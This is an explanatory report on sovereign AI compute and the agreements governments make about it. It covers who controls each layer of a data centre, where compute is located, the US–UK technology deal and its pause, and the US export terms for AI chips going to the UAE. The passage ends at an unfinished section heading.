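# Sovereign AI compute and cross-border compute agreements: who oversees AI training and use abroad

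## What is sovereign AI compute, and why do governments make agreements about it?

Sovereign AI compute is computing power for artificial intelligence that a government says it controls. The computing power comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres, which developers use to train and run AI models. Most governments have very little AI compute on their own territory. Some pay for data centres at home, some rent capacity abroad, and some accept conditions on the chips they import. Others have energy, land or money to spare and invite foreign companies to build data centres. Nearly all of these choices involve another country, so governments make compute agreements, meaning any arrangement between them about hosting, sharing, supplying or accessing AI compute across a border.

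Researchers at Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, list national security, economic competitiveness, a wish to have one's own language and culture in the training data, and influence over global rules as governments' motives. Most of these involve a fear of dependence. The NZ Herald reported that some officials are alarmed by how much they depend on foreign companies and governments for compute. It also quoted Vili Lehdonvirta, an Oxford professor who studies where compute is located, comparing the future influence of countries that produce compute to that of oil producers.

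Governments are also starting far behind the biggest US technology companies. Deloitte, the consultancy, predicted that more than $100 billion would be committed to sovereign AI compute worldwide in 2026. The biggest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters that year, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026).

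### Inside an AI data centre

An AI data centre is a building, or group of buildings, full of computers that train and run AI systems. The chips sit in racks, which are cabinets a little over two metres tall. Nvidia's NVL72, an industry-standard rack, holds 72 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work) and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data centre draws about 10 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size and location of AI infrastructure.

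Fans cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it to large chillers outdoors. Backup generators, usually diesel, cover power cuts. The chillers are big enough to show up in satellite images, which makes a large site hard to hide. However, Epoch says it often does not know who is using the chips once a site is running.

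Export rules and debates about AI regulation often use two measures. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a chip, and a model's training compute is usually measured as the total FLOP in its training run. Epoch puts the total for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. The run used the equivalent of roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP per H100 equivalent. Total processing performance (TPP) rates a chip's computing power, regardless of how long the chip runs. US export rules use TPP, and an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

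Because chips differ so much, analysts also count in H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this method but warns that it leaves out memory and software, which matter a good deal in practice. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

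Training and inference make different demands on this hardware. Training makes a model from data, with tens of thousands of chips or more working on a single job and constantly exchanging results. It works best over extremely fast connections and can falter when hardware breaks down, as Satariano, Mozur and colleagues explained in the *New York Times*, and one run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. All this pushes developers to keep a run at one site. Splitting it between sites would let them use spare electricity wherever they found it, but every extra link can fail. Epoch guesses that single-site training will stay the norm for a couple of years, though it is far from sure.

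Inference is running the finished model to get answers or actions. A popular service may need a huge number of chips in total, but it handles requests separately, and one copy of a model needs only a tiny fraction of the number of chips used to train it. An operator can therefore load a copy of the model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) at another site and send users' requests there. Distance hardly affects response time for text. Epoch calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to get from Texas to New York, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a thousand words.

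*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, 2024) partly conflicts with that. The experts interviewed for the paper expected inference to stay near users, because delay spoils uses such as voice assistants and moving data costs money. Both can be true, since Epoch makes an exception for uses such as self-driving cars. The interviews also suggested that older, slower chips would be good enough for inference, but this now looks less likely because newer models use far more compute on each answer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells the chips, said the compute needed was "easily 100 times" what the industry had expected a year earlier.

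Training is easier to oversee than inference. A training run is large and stays in one place for weeks or months, so a regulator who knows where it is can go there, while inference can move to another country with little warning.

The location of a large site depends mostly on electricity. Epoch expects US AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of US generation, about half of France's and about 90% of Britain's. France or Britain can host a few very large sites, but neither could host what the United States hosts without rebuilding its power system. This is a large part of why governments seek compute abroad.

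### What "sovereign" can refer to

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereign AI as the ability to govern important AI systems in line with national law while keeping enough autonomy over data, compute, models and safety controls. It treats sovereign AI as a matter of degree. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI now sell "sovereignty" products, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) called the concept ambiguous after surveying these products.

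The term "sovereign AI compute" is less ambiguous when applied to each layer of a particular data centre. Different parties in different countries can govern the land, own the building, run the data centre or its cloud service, supply the chips, develop the model, hold the encryption keys to the stored data, and supply the electricity. The host state is the country where the data centre stands. A company's home state is the country where it has its headquarters, and one site can involve several home states. A customer state is one whose government or citizens use compute located in another country.

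A government might pay for a data centre in its own country, fill it with Nvidia chips, hire a US cloud company to run it and give its civil servants a US developer's model.

| Layer | Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | The host government | Planning, local law, whether police or inspectors may enter |
| Building | The host government, as owner | Who may occupy the site, and on what lease |
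| Operator | The US cloud company | Which customers get capacity, which staff have administrator access, what records to keep |
| Chips | Nvidia, within US export rules | Whether more chips, spare parts and software updates arrive |
| Model | The US developer | What the model will refuse to do, when it changes, whether to withdraw it |
| Encryption keys | Whichever party the contract names | Who can read the stored data |
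| Power | The grid company or a private plant | How much of the site can run |

The government that paid for everything has final authority over the land and the building, and over the electricity if it also controls the grid. It can pass laws, send in the police or cut the power. These are blunt tools, and a government that seized the building might not have the staff or software to run the chips inside.

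The operator's row causes the most trouble, because a company answers to its home state as well as to the host state. In June 2025 Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate hearing under oath that it could not guarantee that data in France would stay out of reach of US authorities, according to Ciphertalk's *Sovereign Compute*. Customers can partly protect themselves by holding their own encryption keys, but the keys protect stored data better than data in use, because a model normally has to process a question unencrypted to answer it.

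*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes two grounds on which international law recognises a state's jurisdiction. The territorial principle covers what happens on the state's soil, and the nationality principle covers its own people and companies wherever they act. Two or three governments can therefore claim authority over the same data centre. According to the paper, whether a government can actually access data or stop a computation depends on its enforcement power, how far the company cooperates and existing agreements between states.

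Liu and Turobov (2026) reach much the same view from industrial data in *AI supply chain country report*. Companies headquartered in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese firms hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov write that neither having a company's headquarters in a country nor hosting a supply chain position there is enough by itself to establish government control.

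Some sites come closer to the ideal. Mistral, a French AI developer, is building its own data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel near Paris, with 13,800 Nvidia chips and 44 megawatts of capacity (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The land, owner and developer are French, but the chips are American, and the site has less than a twentieth of Colossus 2's power capacity. Most frontier developers do not even own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*.

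A country that wanted to control every layer would need its own chip industry, and the Brookings researchers judge such control infeasible for almost any country. The figures on where compute is located give little reason to doubt them. If they are right, a government can realistically choose only which layers to control and what to ask of the foreigners who control the rest, and agreements are one way to make those requests.

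### Where the compute is

In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford made the first systematic attempt to map AI compute by country. They went through the websites and customer interfaces of six cloud providers, three American and three Chinese, and listed every "cloud region", a cluster of linked data centres that a customer can choose to use. They also noted which Nvidia GPUs each region offered. Only 39 countries had a cloud region, and 30 had one with GPUs.

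"Compute North vs. Compute South" sorted countries by what their chips were suited to. The "Compute North" was the United States, China and 15 other countries that offered chips suited to training. The "Compute South" was 13 countries that offered only the older V100, suited mainly to inference. All other countries were in the "Compute Desert". Outside the United States, only the Netherlands had a cloud region with the H100, then the best chip available.

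A second study, *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), added three European providers, for a total of nine with about 70% of the world market. It separates three levels of compute sovereignty: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the study's main counts. Of 225 cloud regions, 132 had AI chips. These were in 33 countries, nine of which had hardware fit only for inference. The United States had 26 of the 132 regions, China 22 and the EU 27. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries met a strict test that requires data centres at home under domestically owned providers. Also requiring domestic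 chip suppliers would cut the list further, because most of the chips came from Nvidia.

Both studies count regions, not the chips in each one, because providers keep chip numbers secret. This makes China's position look stronger than it is. In the 2023 census, China had 27 GPU regions and the United States had 22.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap is widening. The United States took 60 to 63% of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch figures reprinted in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number over the whole period, but its share of compute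 was smaller because those chips were weaker.

The figure for China is less certain. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, and its middle estimate would be roughly a third of China's total compute. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad and use them over a network, a practice known as remote access, which a count by location cannot capture. The American share is better supported because Epoch also found, using a separate dataset of GPU clusters, that about three-quarters of the world's capacity was in the United States in May 2025.

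Ownership of AI compute is about as concentrated as its location. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chip supply is also concentrated. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of total AI compute and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

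Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these included many of the biggest, so the American share by investment value was 48%. Chinese companies had 5% by value and operators from the host country had 11%. They could not identify the operator for projects worth the other 36%, and without those projects the American share is about three-quarters. These numbers are rough because they come from press reports and announcements, use investment as a stand-in for computing power, and stop before the large Gulf projects of 2025. They are still the best evidence that foreign companies often run a country's data centres.

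### Four kinds of agreement

Compute agreements fall into four broad kinds, and real ones often mix them.

A technology deal is a general, usually non-binding promise to cooperate on AI, research and investment, such as the US–UK deal of September 2025. The country with the big AI companies wants markets and favorable rules for them, and its partner wants investment and early access to the technology.

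In a chip supply agreement with conditions, one government allows its companies' chips to go abroad, and the recipient accepts rules about who may use them and how. The supplier's government wants to sell chips without strengthening its rivals. The recipient wants many chips quickly and may have much to offer in return. For example, Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe Gulf states attracting developers with energy and capital.

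A data embassy is a set of servers in a foreign country that hold a state's data and systems under an agreement with the host. The agreement usually makes the premises inviolable, so the host's officials may not enter, search or seize them without consent. The state that owns the data wants it to survive an invasion or a disaster at home, and the host wants the business and a reputation for safety.

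Pooled public compute is a machine that several governments pay for and share. Members want capacity they could not justify alone, and the host country also gains skills and spending. The standard example is the LUMI supercomputer in Kajaani, Finland, which belongs to a joint undertaking of European governments and has 11,912 GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's American rival. In 2024, Lehdonvirta and colleagues thought LUMI was large enough to be a serious alternative to the commercial cloud for AI development, but it now looks modest against the 100,000 H100-equivalents behind Grok 4. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a 2026 paper from the Portulans Institute, makes a more limited case for pooling, arguing that governments need enough shared compute to fall back on, or companies can ignore their rules when the rules matter most.

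### Who knows, who may inspect, who can compel

Oversight is a public authority's ability to know what developers are training or running, to inspect it, and to require changes or impose penalties. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* explains that compute is a promising place to start because policymakers can use it to monitor AI development, direct resources to useful ends and enforce restrictions. The paper also warns that many of the methods are not ready, and that clumsy versions would threaten privacy and concentrate power.

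In the invented data centre with the US operator, the operator knows its customers and how many chips each one uses, and the developer knows its model. The host government knows what it has required them to report. Norway already requires data centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads, but most countries had no similar rule when Lehdonvirta and colleagues wrote. Home states can be just as badly informed. ChinaTalk points out that Washington cannot tell how much compute Chinese firms rent from cloud companies unless those companies must find out who their customers are, who owns them and what they use the service for (know-your-customer checks).

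The host state's officials can normally enter a data center to inspect it, unless an agreement has made the building inviolable. Entry alone tells them little, because a rack training a dangerous model looks like any other rack. They also need the operator's records, compute of their own, and probably access to the model. A Duke University page recounts a discussion of the gap between countries with and without compute. One risk it identified was that governments without affordable capacity cannot build, test or audit AI systems.

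The state that hosts a data center can fine its operator or shut the site, and the operator's home state can give the company orders that apply in every country where it works. The United States can also withhold further shipments of chips. A state that rents compute abroad has no direct authority over the data center or the company, so what it can enforce depends on how much the developer wants access to its market and on the terms its officials negotiated.

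## What do governments promise each other in technology deals such as the US–UK one?

The US and UK governments promise each other very little in the Technology Prosperity Deal, which President Donald Trump and Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, signed in September 2025 during Trump's state visit to Britain. The deal covers AI, civil nuclear power, fusion and quantum computing. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, a short document dated 18 September at Chequers, calls the two governments "Participants" and uses the word "intend" for almost everything they plan to do.

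### The AI terms

The memorandum offers a route to compute only for researchers. The governments intend to set up joint programmes in fields such as biotechnology, precision medicine and fusion, and to allocate compute to them through each country's AI research resource. In the US, the National AI Research Resource lets researchers apply for time on government and company machines. The UK's resource is a group of public supercomputers, including Isambard-AI in Bristol. Researchers would go through existing review processes, and the memorandum doesn't specify or reserve any number of chips or hours, so a joint project might win time on a machine in the other country but isn't guaranteed any.

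The governments also intend to promote "full stack" AI exports, meaning chips, data centres and models sold as a package. In principle this helps both countries' companies, but American companies supply most of the layers, judging by the ownership figures above. In the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said that with the deal the United States "is exporting its world-class tech stack". The UK government's *US-UK pact will boost advances in drug discovery* led with medical research, then mentioned more than 5,000 potential jobs in a new AI zone in the North East of England.

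On security, the governments only intend to explore "opportunities for collaboration in building secure AI infrastructure". They don't define "secure" or set a standard for protecting model weights from theft.

The part of the memorandum closest to oversight covers the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, two government bodies that study and test advanced AI models. They are to work on measurement and standards, better understand what the most advanced models can do, and exchange staff. This could be useful because two institutes that measure danger the same way can check each other's results. But the memorandum gives neither institute the power to demand a model from a developer or visit the site where the developer trained it.

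The nuclear terms are much more specific than the AI terms, which contain no deadlines or quantities. The governments aim to review reactor designs within two years, license sites within one, and stop depending on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028.

### What the governments left out

The memorandum creates no legally binding obligations and commits neither government to spend anything. When an MP asked about its legal status, Narayan (2026) answered for the government in *Trade Agreements* that it was "a political and policy-level understanding". According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' briefing *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025), neither government has to change its laws, policies or trade rules in any specific way.

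Either government can end the deal by written notice. If they can't agree on an end date, it ends 180 days after the notice.

The memorandum also does not cover inspecting data centres, reporting accidents, giving notice of large training runs or sharing operators' customer records. Suppose a US developer trains a model in a British data centre, and the model turns out to be good at breaking into hospital networks. The memorandum does not oblige the developer to tell either government, or either government to tell the other. It gives British officials no right to the training records. Both governments would rely on their national laws and on whatever the developer chose to share.

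It would be a little unfair to criticise a technology and trade memorandum for not being a safety treaty. Non-binding texts are quick to sign and can lead to real changes. The Economic Prosperity Deal, the wider US–UK trade deal of May 2025, is not legally binding, but at the end of December 2025 the US Trade Representative published a formal notice creating the 13,000-tonne beef quota that the United States had promised British farmers. The first British beef arrived in March 2026, according to *UK-US Economic Prosperity Deal* (Lentini and Adam, 2026), a review for the business lobby BritishAmerican Business, but progress on steel stalled.

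I think the beef promise worked because it was a number that an agency could write into its own rules. The AI terms contain nothing comparable for officials to implement. One of them, "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", could describe almost any policy.

### The companies' investment pledges

Most of the publicity was about investment by companies. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google, CoreWeave and others announced £31 billion alongside the deal, mostly for AI infrastructure. According to Tech Policy Press' *'Tech Prosperity Deal' Binds UK to US AI Dominance Strategy*, the largest pledges were £22 billion from Microsoft, £5 billion over two years from Google, and £1.5 billion from the cloud company CoreWeave. Microsoft's pledge includes a supercomputer with more than 23,000 GPUs, to be built with the British company Nscale.

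The memorandum includes none of these company commitments, but people often confuse the two. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) valued the agreement at $40 billion, although it commits no funds. That figure is roughly the companies' £31 billion in dollars. In evidence to Parliament in May 2026, the British government's Department for Business and Trade gave a larger figure, counting £150 billion of commitments from US companies "as part of the deal", across all the technologies it covers.

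OpenAI's Stargate UK was the first big pledge to falter. It was a plan to run OpenAI's models on chips in Britain, partly for public services and national security. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* quotes Nscale's original announcement, in which OpenAI would only "explore offtake of up to 8,000 Nvidia GPUs" in early 2026, with the potential to reach 31,000 over time. When OpenAI paused the project in April 2026, nobody had applied for planning permission or started building at Cobalt Park, the only site the companies had named.

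OpenAI blamed energy costs and regulation for pausing Stargate UK. It said it would go ahead "when the right conditions" allowed long-term investment, according to City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*. The regulation was largely about copyright. Ministers had first planned to let developers train on copyrighted work, then backed away after protests from musicians and other artists. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory excuse "laughable", since the rest of Europe has similar copyright issues. Bill McCluggage, a former government IT chief, told Computer Weekly that the energy and copyright worries were real, but that OpenAI was also reducing risk before a stock market listing and might be pressing ministers for better terms. He may well be right about the risk, since OpenAI was also not planning to expand its main Stargate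 site in Texas, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pauses UK Stargate project*.

In July, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project.

The largest pledge later shrank. In October 2026, Slashdot's *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up* (2026) relayed a report that Microsoft had dropped its plan to be the main customer for Nscale's supercomputer in Essex after learning that the site might not get enough grid power until the early to mid-2030s.

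Other companies continued with their plans. The Department for Business and Trade said in May that Google was on track to spend its £5 billion and that CoreWeave was moving ahead with data centres in Lanarkshire.

Diplomacy seems to have made little difference to investment. Byrne's *Build, don't beg* (July 2026) draws on evidence that investors gave to the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, which he chairs. Blackstone, Microsoft and CoreWeave told the committee that they were investing because of Britain's courts, capital markets, universities and workforce, and would do so whether or not the deal was suspended. They complained about energy prices, planning and the grid, and one investor called an electricity connection by 2029 "quick". Companies have a reason to tell MPs that they are committed, and Microsoft left the Essex project three months later. But it reportedly left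 because of a problem the investors had raised.

### The pause and the partial restart

By the time OpenAI paused its project, the governments' own deal had been on hold for months. In December 2025 British officials confirmed that the United States had stopped implementing it. According to Reuters, US officials were frustrated by Britain's online safety rules, its digital services tax and its food standards. British ministers replied that they would not negotiate away the tax or the digital rules.

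None of those three subjects appears in the memorandum's AI terms. A sentence near the end links them to the memorandum, which "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal. Kratsios relied on that section when he announced the pause. In a post quoted in Xinhua's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025), he said that work would resume once Britain had made "substantial progress in implementing its commitments" under the trade deal. The memorandum requires progress but does not specify which country must make it.

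So the 180-day notice period for leaving the deal gave Britain little protection. The United States could suspend work at once by citing a condition that it could judge for itself, and Britain had no arbitrator or committee to appeal to. A ministerial working group was supposed to supervise the deal, but the governments only planned to convene it within six months of the memorandum taking effect.

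Some of the work resumed in early 2026. In February, Reuters relayed a *Financial Times* report that officials had tentatively restarted talks on civil nuclear technology and a joint fusion summit, but the report did not mention AI. In the Business and Trade Committee's *Letter from the Minister of State for Trade* (2026), dated 8 May, Sir Chris Bryant confirmed that the nuclear part had reopened in January and said that the working group would meet once cooperation resumed in full. An MP asked about the working group again a few weeks later. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trade Agreements* (2026) replied that ministers were still holding discussions with the US administration, including on the deal's joint initiatives, but did not say that the group existed.

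### The deal under Andy Burnham

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026. Before taking office, he had suggested that he would enforce technology rules more strictly and drop Starmer's "tech boosterism", according to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026). Meanwhile, British diplomats were telling Trump's officials that Burnham would not target US technology firms, PoliticsHome reported in *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

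The main dispute since then has been over the digital services tax. Britain takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users, if the company earns more than £500 million worldwide and £25 million from those users. Most of the companies big enough to pay are American. Trump threatened 100% tariffs on countries with such taxes, and in August Britain signalled that it might reconsider (Ventura 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Kirkwood adds that the government's position was to replace the tax with a global solution once there was one. In late October 2026 the tax and the Online Safety Act were still in force, the two governments remained deadlocked over them, and the technology deal was only partly restored.

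In September, Burnham told the United Nations that Britain was building an AI defence partnership with the United States, and he called for global AI rules, which Trump rejects (Stan, 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in December 2026, and Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree an AI safety pact in Manchester in November 2027. Few people know what the pact would contain, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, and it would need American and Chinese approval.

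### Was it a good deal for Britain?

Supporters of the deal can point to American capital and expertise. Britain needs the capital if it wants large data centres soon, and the UK AI Security Institute gains from working with its American counterpart because most of the leading developers are American. British scientists might also get time on American machines. Britain gave up no legal power to regulate, because nothing in the text is binding. The Department for Business and Trade says its trade deals "will always respect the regulatory autonomy" of both countries.

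Critics answer that the pressure can work without a legal obligation. Kirkwood worries that Britain will trade away its powers over digital companies for closer ties with Washington, without a clear benefit in return. Lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* expected the deal to influence British law and regulation for years. Byrne wants American investment but warns against becoming a "passive rule-taker" of US digital standards, partly because British rules have to work with the EU's.

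The critics have the better evidence on pressure, because Washington used the deal as leverage within three months of signing it, over rules that have little to do with AI. Their case that the pressure worked is weaker, because Britain had not given up the tax or the online safety rules more than ten months after the pause. The AI terms may have been too limited to give Washington much leverage. Britain lost some joint research and staff exchanges, but a 100% tariff would hurt it far more.

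It is harder to judge whether the deal makes Britain more dependent on American companies. If the pledged data centres are built, these companies will own or occupy many of them, and the memorandum gives Britain no say over how they run. Britain would be in the same position without the memorandum, since the companies say they would have come anyway. A government that wanted a say would have to get it through planning permission, its own legislation or its contracts with the companies.

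### Other American deals, and China's offer

The United States signed similar deals with Japan and South Korea in October 2025 and with Finland in October 2026. The Japanese and Korean texts also state intentions, promote full-stack exports and pair the US testing centre with the partner's own AI safety institute. In the Korean deal, the two governments also intend to remove barriers to new ways of hosting data. US cloud companies have long complained about such barriers in Korean rules.

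Two other American initiatives deal with supply. Pax Silica is a declaration that the United States and partners including Britain, Japan and South Korea launched in December 2025, the same month that Washington paused the British deal. The signatories want to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres, and keep sensitive technology away from rival countries. The American AI Exports Program comes from an executive order that Trump signed in July 2025. Groups of US companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the government supports the packages it chooses with financing and diplomacy.

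| Arrangement | Date | Legal force | Compute terms | Oversight terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK deal | September 2025 | Not binding | Research compute through existing schemes; promotion of full-stack exports | Testing institutes share methods and staff |
| US–Japan deal | October 2025 | Not binding | Promotion of full-stack exports | Testing institutes cooperate |
| US–South Korea deal | October 2025 | Not binding | Promotion of full-stack exports; fewer barriers to data hosting | Testing institutes cooperate |
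| Pax Silica | December 2025 | Not binding | Secure supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres | None for AI models; protection of sensitive technology |
| American AI Exports Program | July 2025 | Instructs US agencies; puts no duty on foreign governments | Packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications | Sellers must follow US export controls |

The strictest term in the table, the last one, applies to American sellers. The Gulf agreements put conditions on the buyers too.

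The EU's offer to Britain is so far no firmer than America's. At a summit in late 2026, the EU and Britain agreed to launch a digital partnership that "could cover" AI security and safety, according to *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?* by techUK, the British technology industry's trade body.

China offers other governments infrastructure more directly, often with a loan and a Chinese contractor. In 2021, Senegal opened a national data centre built with Chinese finance and Huawei equipment, and its president ordered officials to move government data there from servers abroad. This brought the data under Senegalese law but left the country relying on a foreign lender and supplier. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, China published a plan for global AI governance that included helping developing countries with computing power and data centres, and it proposed a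 new world organisation for AI cooperation.

AI chips are the weak part of China's offer, because its manufacturers struggle to meet demand at home and buyers also have to consider how Washington will react. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 Huawei AI servers, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. China has an advantage in models, since several Chinese developers publish their model weights. A government can download the weights and run the model on its own machines, where Beijing cannot switch it off.

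## On what terms do Gulf states host US AI chips?

Gulf states can host US AI chips if Washington approves the recipient organisations and trusts them to keep the chips away from China. Gulf governments also promise to invest very large sums in the United States. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most developed arrangement. It began with a vague framework in May 2025, and since July 2026 a detailed US regulation has set out who can get the chips.

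### The May 2025 framework

When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. According to the four-sentence summary in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), the United States agrees to help the UAE launch a 1-gigawatt AI data centre, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, "while meeting robust US security standards". Both governments agree to make it easier for UAE funds to invest in the United States, and to set up a working group within 30 days to carry out and monitor the plan.

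According to the US Department of Commerce press release *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, would build the campus on ten square miles and run it with several US companies. Only US hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers would have access to the compute, and the two governments would tighten know-your-customer checks. From the campus, the cloud companies could serve the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE.

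Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said in the same release that American companies "will operate the data centers". That is a stronger claim than saying they will run them in partnership with G42, and the difference matters because the operator keeps the customer records. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

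The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. G42 (2025) says it is building the cluster for OpenAI, with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and SoftBank as partners. The full 5-gigawatt campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a US think tank (The National, 2025). One B200 is more powerful than an H100, so the campus would hold much more compute than Colossus 2 does now. It could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026).

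In return, Reuters reported, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the American data centres of Stargate, the joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. In Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026), Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, put the country's total US investment commitment at $1.4 trillion over ten years. That figure covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI.

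### The unpublished terms

The four-sentence summary mentions "joint commitments" on protecting technology but doesn't list them, specify which security standards the campus must meet, or explain how the know-your-customer checks would work. It omits the promise to cut AI ties with China, so nobody outside the two governments can tell whether that promise covers Chinese equipment, investors, staff or customers.

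The first big chip approvals were just as opaque. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, from November 2025, allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the department did not describe. People familiar with the approvals also declined to describe the requirements to Bloomberg's Mackenzie Hawkins for *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*.

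G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described the requirements roughly in an interview with Bloomberg, mentioning safeguards against unauthorised remote access and against diversion of chips to anyone Washington hasn't approved. He claimed that G42 had already put these in place, according to Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA*. The Commerce Department said it would monitor compliance, but outsiders have no text of the requirements to compare G42's conduct with.

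### The July 2026 rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, published its chip rule for the UAE in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, effective 10 July 2026. The rule removed the UAE from two lists of countries that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and added it to Country Group A:5, which contains the closest US partners on export control.

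Countries in group A:5 normally get generous exemptions, but BIS kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to the UAE and then exempted particular recipients. Exporters can ship these chips without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list.

| Recipient in the UAE | Licence for advanced chips? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No | None |
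| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No | 6 April 2027, unless BIS renews the approval |
| Eight US companies and their subsidiaries | No | None |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | Yes, but BIS "intends to favorably review" applications | Not applicable |
| Everyone else, including state-owned companies and government contractors | Yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

The eight US companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic, another leading developer, is not among them. The eight can also receive certain other controlled goods without a licence, such as thermal cameras for guarding a data centre, while the exemption for G42 and Core42 covers only chips and related computing items.

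Suppose G42 orders Nvidia racks for a hall that only OpenAI will use. Both companies are on the list, so Nvidia can ship the racks without a licence. If the racks are for a state-owned oil company instead, Nvidia has to apply for one, because the exemption for government agencies doesn't cover state-owned corporations.

A company that wants to join the list asks BIS for an advisory opinion. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the company and, if it is approved, start adding it to the list. BIS considers US national security and foreign policy interests, including whether the applicant can comply with the rules and has done so in the past. The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* still calls the process "undefined". The UAE government has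 no formal part in the decision.

In November 2026, BIS issued wider chip rules that kept the UAE licence requirement, with an exception for approved entities. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS also began requiring licences worldwide for chips going to data centres that provide more than a set amount of remote compute to companies headquartered in China.

### Does G42 have to become American?

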